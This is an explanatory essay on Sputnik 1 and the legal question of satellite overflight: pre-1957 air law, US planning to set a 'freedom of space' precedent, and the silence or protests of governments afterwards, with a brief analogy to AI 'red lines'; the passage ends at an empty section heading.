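# Sputnik, the silence of states, and the freedom to orbit over foreign territory

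## What did the law say about flight above a country before 1957?

Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, was an 83.6-kilogram metal sphere that the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. It circled the Earth 1,440 times before it burned up on 4 January 1958, passing over nearly every inhabited country. The Soviet government had not asked any of them for permission, although an airliner on the same route would have needed the consent of every state beneath it. Hardly any government objected. The Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967, allows all states to use outer space freely and prohibits them from claiming any part of it as territory.

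The usual explanation is that governments created the freedom to orbit over foreign territory by not objecting to Sputnik. Whether this is right depends partly on what the law was before 1957, and lawyers in the 1950s disagreed about that. The episode is also relevant to early uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that governments tolerate today without having decided whether to permit them.

### Two conventions and no ceiling

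At the start of the twentieth century some jurists, including the Frenchman Paul Fauchille, argued that the air was free to all. No major government agreed, and according to *Airspace Rights Over the Arctic*, only writers held the doctrine of free upper air. The first diplomatic conference on the subject, in Paris in 1910, failed because delegates could not agree what privileges foreign aircraft should have, but none of the European governments there accepted that the air above its territory lay outside its domain. During the First World War, the belligerents asserted full control of their skies and neutral states refused passage.

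In Article 1 of the Paris Convention of 1919, the parties recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory". This principle, airspace sovereignty, gives a state exclusive legal authority over the air above its land and coastal waters. The parties granted each other's aircraft innocent passage, or harmless transit, in peacetime. But a state could fix the route, close areas for military reasons and forbid cameras on board, and military aircraft needed special authorisation.

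The Chicago Convention of 1944, which still governs civil aviation, has the same Article 1. Its Article 8 could be read to cover satellites such as Sputnik, since it forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over a state's territory without that state's special authorisation. But Lyon pointed out in *Space Vehicles, Satellites, and the Law*, an article from the first years of spaceflight, that no state had ever sought such permission for a satellite.

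There were two ways around Article 8. First, the Soviet Union had not joined the convention, though its own Air Code claimed complete and exclusive sovereignty over Soviet airspace in nearly the same words. Second, a satellite might not be an "aircraft", an argument that mattered more because it would also cover American satellites. The drafters had left the definition of "aircraft" to technical annexes. The 1919 annexes, which open with *The Marking of Aircraft*, list balloons, kites, airships and flying machines. The later Chicago definition, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reproduces in *What is an Aircraft?*, covers machines that "derive support in the atmosphere from the reactions of the air". Wings and gas balloons get their support this way, but a satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that, as it falls, the Earth's surface curves away beneath it.

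A month after the launch, Eugène Pépin, who directed the air law institute at McGill University in Montreal, argued in *Legal Problems Created by the Sputnik* that a satellite is not an aircraft within the meaning of the convention. He added that it travels outside the airspace the convention covers.

Those are separate claims, and the second is much weaker. If a satellite is not an aircraft, Article 8 does not apply to it, but it could still trespass under Article 1, which does not mention aircraft. The Dutch lawyer Daniel Goedhuis argued this in 1958. Lyon reports his view that Article 1 acknowledges a general principle that exists independently of the treaties, while the definition of aircraft is a technicality. Goedhuis found no evidence in the records of either conference that states saw no need for rights above the height at which aircraft fly.

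A state's sovereignty therefore extended as high as its "airspace", but nobody had defined how high that was. Delegates at Paris and Chicago did not discuss outer space or set an upper limit on airspace (Terrill, 1999, *The Air Force Role in Developing International Outer Space Law*). Where the English text has "air space", the French text in the U.S. Senate's bilingual print, *International Air Navigation* (1919), has *espace atmosphérique* (atmospheric space), which suggests that sovereignty ends where the atmosphere does. But the atmosphere thins gradually and has no clear upper edge. Air resistance brought Sputnik down after three months, so in a physical sense it had been flying through air the whole time.

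### What the lawyers thought

On the broadest view, a state's sovereignty extended upward without limit. In 1906 the English jurist John Westlake held that a state's right "remains the same whatever the distance", and as late as 1952 Ming-Min Peng, a graduate of the McGill institute, read "airspace" in the Chicago Convention as all space accessible to man. The Soviet scholar Yevgeny Korovin gave the best argument for this view in the 1930s. According to *A Concise History of Space Law* (Doyle, 2010), he noted that a craft overhead could photograph the people below, bomb them or drop contraband, and concluded that neither its height nor its speed could change its legal status. By 1959 Korovin had changed sides and was dismissing sovereignty in outer space as a return from Copernicus to Ptolemy.

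Astronomy does pose a problem for unlimited sovereignty. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke noted in 1946 that, because the globe rotates, every country would claim a large part of the universe in a day. C. Wilfred Jenks, a British international lawyer, developed the point in 1956. Because the Earth spins and travels round the Sun, and the Sun moves through the galaxy, no region of space stays above any one country for even a moment. Jenks thought the projection of territory beyond the atmosphere "wholly ridiculous". The argument is persuasive about the stars but less so about a camera 200 kilometres up, which was the kind of thing Korovin had been worried about.

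Most writers therefore expected a limit at some height. The leading figure was John Cooper, an American who had helped to negotiate the Chicago Convention. In 1948 he asked officers at the US Naval War College to suppose that country A, at war with country C, fired missiles at it across neutral country B, far above the airspace, where B could not intercept them. Would A have violated B's neutral rights? There is no record of an answer. Cooper changed his own view of where the limit should be. He first based it on the reach of the Earth's gravity, reasoning that a state needs authority wherever a released object would fall on it. By 1956 he preferred three layers. A state would have full sovereignty up to the ceiling of ordinary aircraft, about 30 miles. Above that, up to 300 miles, would be a "contiguous zone", still under the state's sovereignty but open to non-military craft on their way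 up or down. Flight above 300 miles would be free.

The common model for that freedom was the high seas, where ships of all nations sail without asking permission. Oscar Schachter, a lawyer at the United Nations, thought that free use, as on the oceans, would best serve research in space. Jenks and Cooper made the same comparison, and Jenks added that the UN General Assembly might make the detailed rules. But navies also fight on the high seas, as Doyle (1997) points out in *Concepts of Space Law Before Sputnik*. Vladimír Mandl, the Czechoslovak author of the first book on space law, had concluded in 1932 that anyone who wished could use a space free of sovereignty as a theatre of war.

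Doyle finds a consensus among the early writers that sovereignty ends where the airspace ends. That is a fair reading, but the consensus settled little because it left the end of the airspace undefined, and the writers did not speak for governments. Many learned scholars had also favoured free air before 1914, and states did not adopt their view. In 1956 Myres McDougal of Yale and the American admiral Chester Ward predicted more bluntly that a nation would shoot down a vehicle overhead if it felt threatened and was able to do so.

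### Law without a text

When no treaty covers a question, international lawyers look to customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from a general practice that states accept as law. For example, governments treated foreign ambassadors as immune from arrest for centuries before they put the rule into a general treaty in 1961. For a practice to become law, states must accept it as legally required or permitted, not merely convenient. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Most governments roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, but this has not become a legal rule because none of them believes it would be illegal to leave the carpet out.

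A state that dislikes where a practice is heading can make a protest, a formal statement that it regards another state's conduct as unlawful or does not accept the claim behind it. Suppose foreign trawlers begin to work a bay that a country considers its own. A diplomatic note denying their right to be there is a protest. If the government instead watches the trawlers for forty years and sends nothing, a court may find acquiescence, which is silence that counts as consent because the circumstances called for an objection. (Which circumstances do call for one is a hard question, and the legal test for it decides much of the argument about Sputnik.)

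Practice of this kind can create a permissive baseline, meaning conduct that has come to be treated as allowed, so anyone who wants to forbid it must change the rule. For instance, ships may cross the open ocean, and a government that wants to close part of it has to persuade other governments. In debates about AI, an agreed ban on a specified use or behaviour of AI, such as letting a system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, is called a red line. A red line is harder to establish once the use it would ban is already treated as allowed.

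Unlike a ship on the high seas, a foreign aircraft needed the consent of the country it flew over. If orbit counted as airspace, the Soviet Union therefore had to obtain permission from dozens of governments, but if the law treated orbit like the high seas, any government that objected had to get the law changed.

State practice before 1957 gave little guidance. In July 1950 the United States signed an agreement with Britain before firing test missiles through the airspace of the Bahamas, then a British colony. Doyle believes this was the first agreement of its kind. But it is weak evidence of what the Americans thought the law required at great heights, because they also built tracking stations on islands along the range and would have needed British consent for those anyway.

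### The path of Sputnik 1

Sputnik's orbit was an ellipse with its lowest point about 215 kilometres above the surface and its highest about 939. Set against limits that lawyers had proposed in the preceding years, most of which Lyon collects, those heights put the satellite on both sides of the law:

| Proposed upper limit of sovereignty | Height | Sputnik's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of ordinary aircraft (Cooper, 1956) | about 48 km (30 miles) | wholly above |
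| Height at which wings give no more lift (Haley, 1957) | about 84 km | wholly above |
| Fixed line (Böhme, 1956) | 100 km | wholly above |
| Top of the contiguous zone (Cooper, 1956) | 483 km (300 miles) | partly below |
| Top of the contiguous zone, revised (Cooper, September 1957) | 966 km (600 miles) | wholly below |
| Fixed line (Danier, 1952) | 1,000 km | wholly below |
| Point where the Sun's pull equals the Earth's (cited by Cooper, 1951) | about 259,000 km | wholly below |

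Cooper published his revised figure in a letter to *The Times* on 2 September 1957, a month before the launch. Under that proposal, Sputnik never left the zone of national sovereignty, and because it was neither ascending nor descending, it had no right of transit there either. Three days later a British air lawyer, Christopher Shawcross, replied in the same newspaper that such a claim was unrealistic, because no state could detect an object moving so far away and so fast, let alone intercept it. Pépin agreed with Shawcross, but neither of them could cite a treaty.

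The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends only on its average distance *a* from the Earth's centre. For Sputnik, *a* was the Earth's radius plus the mean of the satellite's lowest and highest heights, or 6,378 + 577 = 6,955 kilometres. The time for one orbit is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where μ, which measures the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². That gives 5,772 seconds, or 96.2 minutes, at an average speed of 7.6 kilometres per second. Sputnik would pass over France, some 1,000 kilometres from north to south, in under two and a half minutes.

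The plane of the satellite's orbit stays nearly fixed with respect to the stars, while the Earth turns eastward inside it by about a quarter of a degree per minute, or 24.1 degrees in the 96.2 minutes of one circuit. Each circuit therefore crossed the equator about 24 degrees, or 2,700 kilometres, west of the one before. Fifteen circuits took 24 hours and 3 minutes and carried the track around the globe to nearly 2 degrees past its starting point. The Earth's equatorial bulge also swings the orbital plane westward, by about 3 degrees a day for an orbit like this one, so each day's tracks fell roughly 5 degrees west of the previous day's and filled the gaps within about five days. Over its life the satellite crossed the equator some 2,880 times. If evenly spread, those crossings would be 14 kilometres apart.

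The orbit was tilted at 65.1 degrees to the equator, so the track reached 65.1 degrees north and south. The band between those latitudes covers 91 per cent of the Earth's surface. Most of Greenland and nearly all of Antarctica lie outside it, but every sovereign state had at least some territory within it.

The Soviet engineers could hardly have avoided sending Sputnik over other countries. The plane of any orbit passes through the centre of the Earth, so a satellite must spend time over both hemispheres, and a rocket fired straight into orbit from the Soviet launch site, at about 46 degrees north, cannot reach an orbit tilted by less than about 46 degrees. Steering round a country is also impractical. Turning the orbital plane by just 10 degrees requires a velocity change of 1.3 kilometres per second, about a sixth of the satellite's orbital speed, and Sputnik had no engine. Even a low satellite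 that stayed exactly above the equator would pass over Ecuador, Brazil and Indonesia.

The consent rules of 1919 and 1944 worked because a pilot who was refused entry could fly around the country. A satellite in low orbit cannot avoid the countries under its track, so a consent rule would have given each of them a veto over any launch, including those of the satellites that the United States was preparing.

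## Did the United States plan to create a precedent?

American officials planned to create a precedent with a satellite of their own. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration decided to orbit a small scientific satellite without asking any country's permission, and to rely on that example when it later wanted to fly cameras over the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Declassified Papers Show US Won Sputnik Race After All*, only a handful of officials knew of this plan, and the scientists who promoted the satellite did not.

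### An unavoidable intruder

American interest in spy satellites began well before anyone in government worried about their legality. In 1946 General Curtis LeMay, who ran research for the Army Air Forces, gave a new advisory group called Project RAND three weeks to find out whether engineers could build a satellite. The Navy also had a satellite proposal. In *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), RAND's engineers said they thought a satellite was feasible but ruled it out as a weapons carrier. They suggested using it to watch the weather, relay messages and observe enemy territory. In *Utility of a Satellite Vehicle for Reconnaissance*, Lipp, Salter and Wehner (1951) studied a satellite that would send television pictures of the ground to receiving stations. By March 1954 RAND had a fuller design, which it expected to return 30 million pictures a year. According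 to the historian R. Cargill Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, that equaled the Air Force's holdings from all sources over the previous 25 years.

The legal difficulty came up in 1952, when the Air Force asked fifteen scientists and industrial specialists, the Beacon Hill group, how to improve its reconnaissance. They warned that any intrusion over Soviet territory would need approval from political authorities "at the highest level". An aircraft with a good enough camera could avoid intruding by photographing the territory from outside the border. The group mentioned satellites only in passing, but recognised that they would have to fly over the Soviet Union.

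Eisenhower wanted those pictures because he feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor and American intelligence knew very little about Soviet forces. In March 1954 he told a group of scientists that modern weapons made it easier for a closed society to plan an attack in secret, and asked them to study the problem. The resulting panel, led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on 14 February 1955.

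The panel's section on intelligence stayed secret until the late 1990s, but a government paper written three months after the report summarises the relevant advice. The panel wanted an immediate programme to put "a very small satellite in orbit around the earth". It also wanted officials to re-examine "the principles or practices of international law with regard to 'Freedom of Space'" in the light of new weapons. The summary lists these proposals together but does not state that the satellite was meant to change the law. According to Hall, the panel intended the small satellite, flying above national airspace, to establish a freedom that military satellites could use afterwards. Yet Killian, who chaired the panel, regarded RAND's reconnaissance satellite as a "peripheral project" and would not support it until after Sputnik.

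### A test of "Freedom of Space"

Scientists had meanwhile provided a suitable occasion for launching a satellite. For the International Geophysical Year (IGY), researchers from 67 nations agreed to observe the whole Earth with comparable instruments between July 1957 and December 1958. Its organisers met in Rome in October 1954 and called on governments to launch satellites as part of it. The American IGY committee asked Washington for support the following March. In April a Moscow newspaper announced a Soviet commission for "interplanetary communications", whose aims included a satellite.

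Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research, drafted the American policy, which went to Eisenhower's advisers on 20 May 1955 as the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955). The paper proposed a satellite of five to ten pounds, to be launched by 1958 with adapted rocket parts at a cost of about $20 million. Eisenhower approved it on 27 May. The paper listed prestige and useful measurements of the upper atmosphere as expected benefits. It also said that a small scientific satellite "will provide a test of the principle of 'Freedom of Space'", and that preliminary studies had found no legal obstacle to launching one.

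The clearest sign of a plan is the instruction at the end that the government seek international auspices, such as the IGY, but only on terms that did not "imply a requirement for prior consent" by any nation under the orbit. In customary law, a government's own conduct is evidence of what it believes the law requires. If Washington had asked India or Brazil for permission to pass overhead, any later satellite it launched without asking would have looked like a breach of its own practice. If it asked nobody and nobody objected, it would have an example to cite. If some government did protest, the dispute would at least be over a ten-pound satellite that carried no camera.

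Not everyone who worked on the paper had understood this. The technical annex compares an equatorial orbit with one that a rocket from Florida could reach, which would carry the satellite as far as 35 degrees north and south. The second orbit would pass over virtually every country between those latitudes, which the engineers counted as a disadvantage because it might require many more "diplomatic negotiations". They also seem not to have noticed that it would miss the Soviet Union, whose southernmost point, near Kushka in Turkmenistan, lay just north of 35 degrees. Sputnik had crossed both superpowers, but the first American satellites, in early 1958, followed orbits like the second one in the annex. They tested the tolerance of Mexico, Egypt and India but never crossed the Soviet Union, which the planners most wanted to photograph.

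A scientific satellite was likely to provoke fewer objections than a military one because it would be small and unarmed, and the Americans intended to publish its orbit. The National Security Council paper also explains that a satellite makes a poor bomber, since a bomb released in orbit carries on alongside it instead of falling. The sponsorship mattered at least as much. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, wrote in an annex that the project raised "basically new questions" of jurisdiction and therefore needed the auspices "least vulnerable to effective criticism". He wanted many nations to speak up for it, to calm fears that might otherwise be boundless. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was represented in the organisation that had endorsed satellites. If Communist governments called the American project a threat, Washington could reply that it was carrying out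 a programme their own scientists had joined.

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower sought Soviet consent for flights by aircraft. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, a plan that became known as Open Skies. Soviet leaders privately rejected it the same day as an attempt to "accumulate target information". Eight days later the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite, for which it would not seek consent. The press secretary's announcement, *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955), presented the satellite as an American contribution to the IGY, and officials had agreed beforehand not to link it with missiles. On 2 August the Soviet academician Leonid Sedov told journalists at a congress in Copenhagen that his country would launch satellites too.

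The administration then had to stop its own armed forces from spoiling the effect. In 1956 it restrained officials from discussing spaceflight in public. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, recalled giving a speech on space in February 1957 and being told the next day not to use the word "space" in future speeches. On 17 November 1956 Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, ordered the service to stop building its reconnaissance satellite. He barred it from making even a mock-up without his personal permission, and from putting a military satellite into orbit before a scientific one under any circumstances. The ban lasted until September 1957.

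Hall attributes these restrictions to a wish to avoid an international debate about freedom of space. An official Air Force history of 1962 is vaguer, mentioning only concern about "possible political repercussions" from a military space vehicle. Hall's explanation seems better. The administration was also short of money for satellites, but that would explain a slower programme, not a rule about which satellite had to fly first.

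### Keeping the law unwritten

A government that hopes to make law by example has an interest in avoiding a treaty until it has set the example. In the spring of 1956 John Cooper, the American air lawyer who had proposed layers of sovereignty, was pressing for a treaty that would allow all craft free passage above the highest layer. He wanted the question on the agenda when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that oversees the Chicago Convention, met in Caracas that June.

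The Air Coordinating Committee, an interdepartmental body, set American policy at ICAO. In letters of 9 and 10 April, Cooper told its chairman that the United States had itself made the issue unavoidable by announcing a satellite. In doing so, he argued, it had accepted that it did not own the space above its territory and had given up any legitimate ground for objecting to foreign satellites there. This was close to Eisenhower's position, though Cooper had no way of knowing it. But Cooper wanted states to agree on the rule in writing, while Eisenhower preferred it to grow out of practice.

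The Air Force opposed Cooper, and Terrill traces its reasons through the committee's files. Dudley Sharp, the assistant secretary of the Air Force, wanted a delay because the proposal touched on satellites, missile tests, mutual inspection and the camera balloons that had drawn Soviet protests that winter. The fullest argument is in a memorandum of 9 May 1956 from Colonel Paul Norton of the service's legal office. Major Hamilton DeSaussure, who had studied under Cooper at McGill, wrote it.

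DeSaussure expected a treaty on outer space to copy the air treaties' rule that foreign military craft need special authorisation. The rule would apply to American space research because it was under military sponsorship. The United States was ahead, so it would lose more than any other country, including the Soviet Union. No foreign government had objected to the American programmes and no foreign programme threatened the United States, so a treaty offered it nothing in return and would only "fetter the unbounded use of outer space for military research and development". The memorandum therefore recommended letting the practice of nations come before any treaty, which was especially valuable "so long as the United States has the capability of leading the way".

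The argument is coherent, but it relied on a mistaken forecast that the United States would launch a satellite before the Soviet Union. It also falls short of full freedom of space, because Norton advised that a state may take reasonable and necessary measures in self-defence outside its own territory. The United States could therefore restrict other nations' use of space if its security required it, and should be ready to accept similar restrictions from them. On that view, a government might lawfully stop a satellite it considered dangerous, which Eisenhower did not want for his reconnaissance satellites.

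In Caracas the American delegation argued that it was too early to discuss the subject, because nobody yet knew what practical problems the law would have to solve. Most other delegations agreed and shelved Cooper's proposal. But ICAO's legal commission recorded that such questions fell within the organisation's functions and that it might take them up at a suitable time.

Sputnik seemed to give ICAO an occasion to take up outer space, and its president, Walter Binaghi, asked several governments whether the moment had come. France wanted a discussion, Canada thought the United Nations was the better place for it, and Britain never replied. The Air Coordinating Committee's lawyers answered in November 1957 that rules made so early might put "unnecessary and undesirable obstacles" in the way of further work. The American representative at ICAO warned that Washington could not count on "keeping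 ICAO's head in the sand". In January 1958 the Air Force's lawyer Daggett Howard nevertheless urged a flat refusal, because discussions would be hard to contain once they began. He also pointed out, fairly, that the only country to have launched a satellite by then was not a member of ICAO, and added that Eisenhower's preference for the United Nations could help delay matters. ICAO discussed outer space but took no formal action, and the subject moved to the United Nations.

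The files suggest something looser than a single two-part strategy. Terrill finds that Eisenhower's circle never properly explained its aim to the armed services, whose officers sometimes worked against it. In early 1957 an Air Force intelligence officer, Major Howard Neumann, recommended an early treaty and saw merit in Cooper's proposal. In January of that year Eisenhower told Congress that he would accept an international agreement to control missiles and satellites, so he was not against all written rules for space. The White House wanted safe passage for reconnaissance satellites, while the Air Force's lawyers wanted no limits on military research. For the moment, having no treaty served both aims best, and there was none when Sputnik flew.

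### How much did the precedent matter?

The historian Walter McDougall made this story widely known in 1985 in *The Heavens and the Earth*, which won a Pulitzer Prize. He argued that the precedent for overflight was the hidden purpose of the scientific satellite. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose reached the same view around the same time. Both worked from a censored copy of the 1955 policy and correctly guessed that the missing passages were about intelligence. Dwayne Day, who spent years getting the records released, reports in The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* that the full text justifies the programme on the grounds of "intelligence purposes". He also found that the intelligence section of Killian's report had recommended both reconnaissance satellites and the policy of freedom of space.

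Day credits Richard Bissell, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official who managed the U-2 spy plane, with the idea. Bissell was assigned to monitor the satellite policy in 1955, and he later put several million dollars of CIA money into the programme when it ran over budget. This is good evidence that the agency cared about the satellite, but it does not prove that Bissell thought of the policy. Day acknowledges that the record may be incomplete.

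The intelligence motive is well established, and Hall is justified in calling the scientific satellite a "stalking horse", a screen that hides a hunter approaching game. It is less clear how much this motive mattered compared with the others. Kenneth Osgood, a historian of Cold War propaganda, is among those who have questioned its importance, and the 1955 policy gives him some support. The policy emphasizes prestige and the benefits for science and missile research, and presents the legal test as an additional advantage. Other records that Day found show senior officials insisting on a satellite that would do useful science, even if that slowed the project somewhat.

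McDougall's case is weakest on the choice of rocket. In August 1955 a committee under the engineer Homer Stewart chose the Navy's Vanguard, a new vehicle based on research rockets, over an Army proposal that used a Redstone ballistic missile. McDougall suspected that Vanguard won because it looked more civilian. But Michael Neufeld of the Smithsonian Institution, whose findings Day summarises, showed that the committee also compared the satellites and the tracking systems, on which the Navy did better. A single vote decided the matter, and nobody knows the reason for that vote. Minutes released later show that Quarles nearly overturned the decision on 16 August by arguing for an Army rocket with the Navy's satellite on top. Quarles was the strongest advocate of the overflight precedent, and he would hardly have proposed this if he had thought a military rocket would ruin it.

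### Did Washington let Moscow go first?

Some writers go further and suggest that Eisenhower was content to lose the race because a Soviet satellite would set the precedent for him. *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, in The Christian Science Monitor, says he "not only expected Sputnik, he welcomed it". McDougall argued more cautiously that the administration would rather have been first but knowingly risked coming second.

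There is substantial evidence for some degree of choice. According to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, the Jupiter-C rocket that the Army launched from Cape Canaveral on 20 September 1956 lacked only a working fourth stage to put a small payload into orbit. Wernher von Braun, the Army's chief rocket designer, lobbied for permission to try, but the Defense Department refused to reconsider its choice of Vanguard. On 5 July 1957 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Quarles that the Soviet Union would try to be first and could probably succeed that year. The administration had already prepared a statement in case the Soviets were first, but it did not speed up its own satellite.

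Quarles's remarks after the launch are the most suggestive evidence. On 8 October he admitted to Eisenhower that the Army could have orbited a satellite two years earlier. (That date seems too early, since the Jupiter-C flight had taken place only thirteen months before.) He and other defense officials had thought it better to keep the satellite separate from military work to stress its peaceful character. He also said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing the freedom of international space.

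But officials can be pleased by a side effect they did not plan, and papers from before the launch suggest that the United States wanted to launch first. The 1955 policy warned that the political effects would be especially serious if the Soviet Union did so. Rockefeller called the contest "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Historians have found no order to wait, and the delay has ordinary explanations. Missiles had priority, and the satellite was not allowed to hold them up. Soviet hydrogen warheads were heavier than American ones, so the Soviet Union had to build more powerful rockets, which also suited satellites. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, dismissed the satellite idea as a "damn orange" in the air, and Vanguard's expected cost had risen from $20 million to $100 million by May 1957.

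Terrill considers it speculative at best to blame the peaceful-satellite policy alone for the Soviet lead, but he thinks Quarles was perhaps willing to accept a Soviet first if it established free passage. The evidence supports little more than that. The policy delayed the American satellite by ruling out a crash programme with military rockets, and the officials responsible knew that Moscow might win. They also underestimated how badly the American public would take it. A deliberate plan to lose would have made little sense, because the United States had its own satellite due within the same eighteen months and could use it to test the freedom to orbit without handing the Soviet Union a triumph.

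## Who protested after Sputnik, and who kept silent?

Historians have found no formal protest by any government against Sputnik 1. On 10 October 1957, six days after the launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told the National Security Council that the satellite had flown over practically every nation and that nobody had protested yet. According to NASA, Sputnik "aroused no diplomatic protests".

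Governments had plenty of time to prepare a protest. Both superpowers had announced satellites in the summer of 1955, and publications around the world printed Sputnik's radio wavelengths about three months before the launch. Pépin recalled that the American announcement had made some American lawyers anxious about a Soviet protest, which never came. But governments had different reasons for keeping quiet, and much of the world's population had no government of its own to object.

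### Washington and its allies

Before Sputnik, the Air Force's lawyers had studied whether an orbit over another country would violate its sovereignty. They advised the headquarters staff that there was no answer, because nobody had launched a spacecraft and no international agreement covered the question. When news of the Soviet launch arrived, several staff officers hurried to General Curtis LeMay, who had commissioned RAND's satellite study in 1946 and was now the Air Force's vice chief of staff. They asked him whether the United States should protest the violation of its sovereignty. LeMay replied, "We were going to orbit their country weren't we?", and the officers dropped the idea.

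Terrill takes this exchange from an account by Will Carroll, whom he also interviewed, so the wording may be approximate. He could not establish whether LeMay knew of Eisenhower's plan for a precedent, but LeMay did not need to know of it to see that a government about to send its own satellites around the world had little to gain from declaring such flights illegal.

Quarles told the council what he had told Eisenhower two days earlier, that the Soviets had helped to establish the freedom of outer space. Decades later, Howard McCurdy, a scholar of space policy, made much the same point to SpaceNews. Because the Soviet Union went first, he said, the United States could follow its precedent without having to argue for it.

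The administration kept quiet even though it could not be sure what was inside the satellite. Eisenhower asked the council about a newspaper story in which two supposed intelligence experts claimed that Sputnik was photographing the United States. Quarles thought the story groundless but admitted they could not be certain. The day after the launch, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon' Circles Earth; Space Era Advent Jolts Washington* (1957) had reported unease in Washington about heavier satellites that could "inspect" other countries' territory, along with congratulations and chagrin.

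According to Schrader's *National Sovereignty in Space*, some Americans urged the government to make every effort to shoot Sputnik down for violating American sovereignty. Their appeal was not a protest in the legal sense, since only a state can make one.

Foreign governments reacted mainly to the change in Soviet prestige and military strength. The acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the council that most allies had stood firm, though some wanted reassurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States in science and arms. Neutral countries congratulated themselves and took the Soviet success as proof that neutrality was wise. Communist China quickly declared that the launch proved Soviet military and scientific supremacy.

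Britain's parliamentary record, Hansard (1957), gives a fuller picture of one ally. On 29 October members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, why Britain lagged behind the Soviet Union and whether a satellite would give its owner a strategic advantage. Nobody in the exchange mentioned sovereignty. Macmillan praised British scientists, who had begun observing Sputnik within 24 hours of the launch, and said the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank had tracked its carrier rocket. (Christopher Shawcross had therefore been wrong to think that no state could detect such an object.)

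For more than four years after Sputnik, the British government tolerated satellites overhead without committing itself to an upper limit on sovereignty. Hansard (1960) records that in June 1960 the Conservative member Sir Richard Glyn asked how often foreign machines had recently violated British airspace and what the government had done to shoot them down. The minister, Ian Orr-Ewing, answered that a Soviet satellite and its rocket had passed over the United Kingdom 35 times since 15 May, and that the government had done nothing. When Glyn cited the Chicago Convention, Orr-Ewing said that questions of international law were not for him. In February 1962, according to Hansard (1962), Edward Heath told the Commons that sovereignty could not extend upwards indefinitely, but that it would be premature to say where it stopped.

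Canada had faced a similar question shortly before Sputnik. In the summer of 1957 an officer on the joint American and Canadian defence board asked the Pentagon whether American intercontinental missiles could lawfully fly through the "upper air space" over Canada. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that states had not agreed on any line between airspace and outer space. American officers used this advice to brief selected Canadians, and by September the officer reported that the Canadian view matched the recommended approach. Canada had raised no objection to the missiles, so it was unlikely to protest against an 84-kilogram satellite.

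### How many governments could have objected?

The United Nations had 82 members in October 1957, compared with 193 today. About a dozen other states were outside it, including Switzerland, Communist China and the two Germanys. The claim that no country objected therefore covers fewer than a hundred governments.

Only nine of the UN's members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Liberia, Libya, Morocco, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia. Most of the rest of the continent was under colonial rule, as were much of the Caribbean and many Pacific islands. Colonies did not conduct their own foreign relations, so when Sputnik passed over the Belgian Congo, for instance, only the Belgian government could have formally protested to Moscow.

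Even independent states did not all have the same chance to react. Britain had observatories that could follow the satellite, and the United States had lawyers who had studied the question in advance. A small new government may have known about Sputnik only from the newspapers. Little published evidence shows what most such governments thought, so it would be a mistake to treat the silence of each one as a legal opinion.

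### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet Union had the most to justify, because it had firmly insisted on sovereignty over its own skies. According to Terrill, it had claimed both the airspace and the outer space above its territory, then reversed its position once Sputnik was in orbit.

The Soviet Air Code referred only to airspace, and Soviet jurists disagreed about how high that went. In 1955 V. I. Lisovsky counted the stratosphere as airspace and put its upper limit at about 75 kilometres, and a Soviet textbook of 1957 adopted his view. A. Kislov and S. Krylov argued in 1956 that sovereignty had no upper limit. Sputnik never came below 215 kilometres, so its flights over foreign territory violated sovereignty on Kislov and Krylov's view but not on Lisovsky's.

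After the launch, Soviet writers favoured an upper limit on sovereignty. On 17 October 1957 the jurist G. Zadorozhny discussed the satellite's legality in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* and put the limit at the greatest height that contemporary aircraft could reach. This suited Soviet interests, but it was also a respectable legal position, close to what many Western lawyers believed.

Another Soviet argument was much worse. Terrill reports that when critics pointed out the reversal, the Soviets claimed for a time that Sputnik had not flown over anyone's territory, but that the territories had passed under Sputnik.

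A satellite moves much faster than the Earth turns beneath it. At the latitude of central France, the ground travels east at about 0.32 kilometres per second, while Sputnik averaged 7.6 kilometres per second. In the two and a half minutes Sputnik took to cross the country, France moved less than 50 kilometres. If the Earth had stopped turning, Sputnik would still have flown over every country along its track, and over the same ones again 96 minutes later.

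The argument would also have excused flights that the Soviet Union certainly did not accept. Leningrad, at 60 degrees north, moves east at about 840 kilometres per hour as the Earth rotates. An American jet flying west over the city at that speed would be stationary relative to the Earth's axis, so one could say that the Soviet Union was passing beneath it. Soviet air defence officers would still have treated the jet as an intruder. An aircraft or satellite is over a country when it is above that country's land, whichever of the two is moving.

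Jenks had made a more careful point about the Earth's motion, and Shawcross thought the word "above" was "inapt" for an object so distant and fast. They meant that a state could not sensibly own a column of outer space, which does not imply that Sputnik was never overhead.

The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit on 31 January 1958. Leonid Sedov, the academician who had announced the Soviet satellite plans in 1955, greeted it in *Pravda*. According to *Community of sputniks* (1958), a Canadian newspaper report, he recalled Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's idea that the two countries should build a "community of sputniks" together.

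This friendly reception is weak evidence that Moscow accepted satellites over its own land, because Explorer 1 never crossed the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet government kept complaining about aircraft. Papers published by the U.S. State Department show that on 21 April 1958 the Soviet embassy rejected as unsatisfactory an American reply about a military flight near Soviet territory on 2 March.

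### Two flights that drew protests

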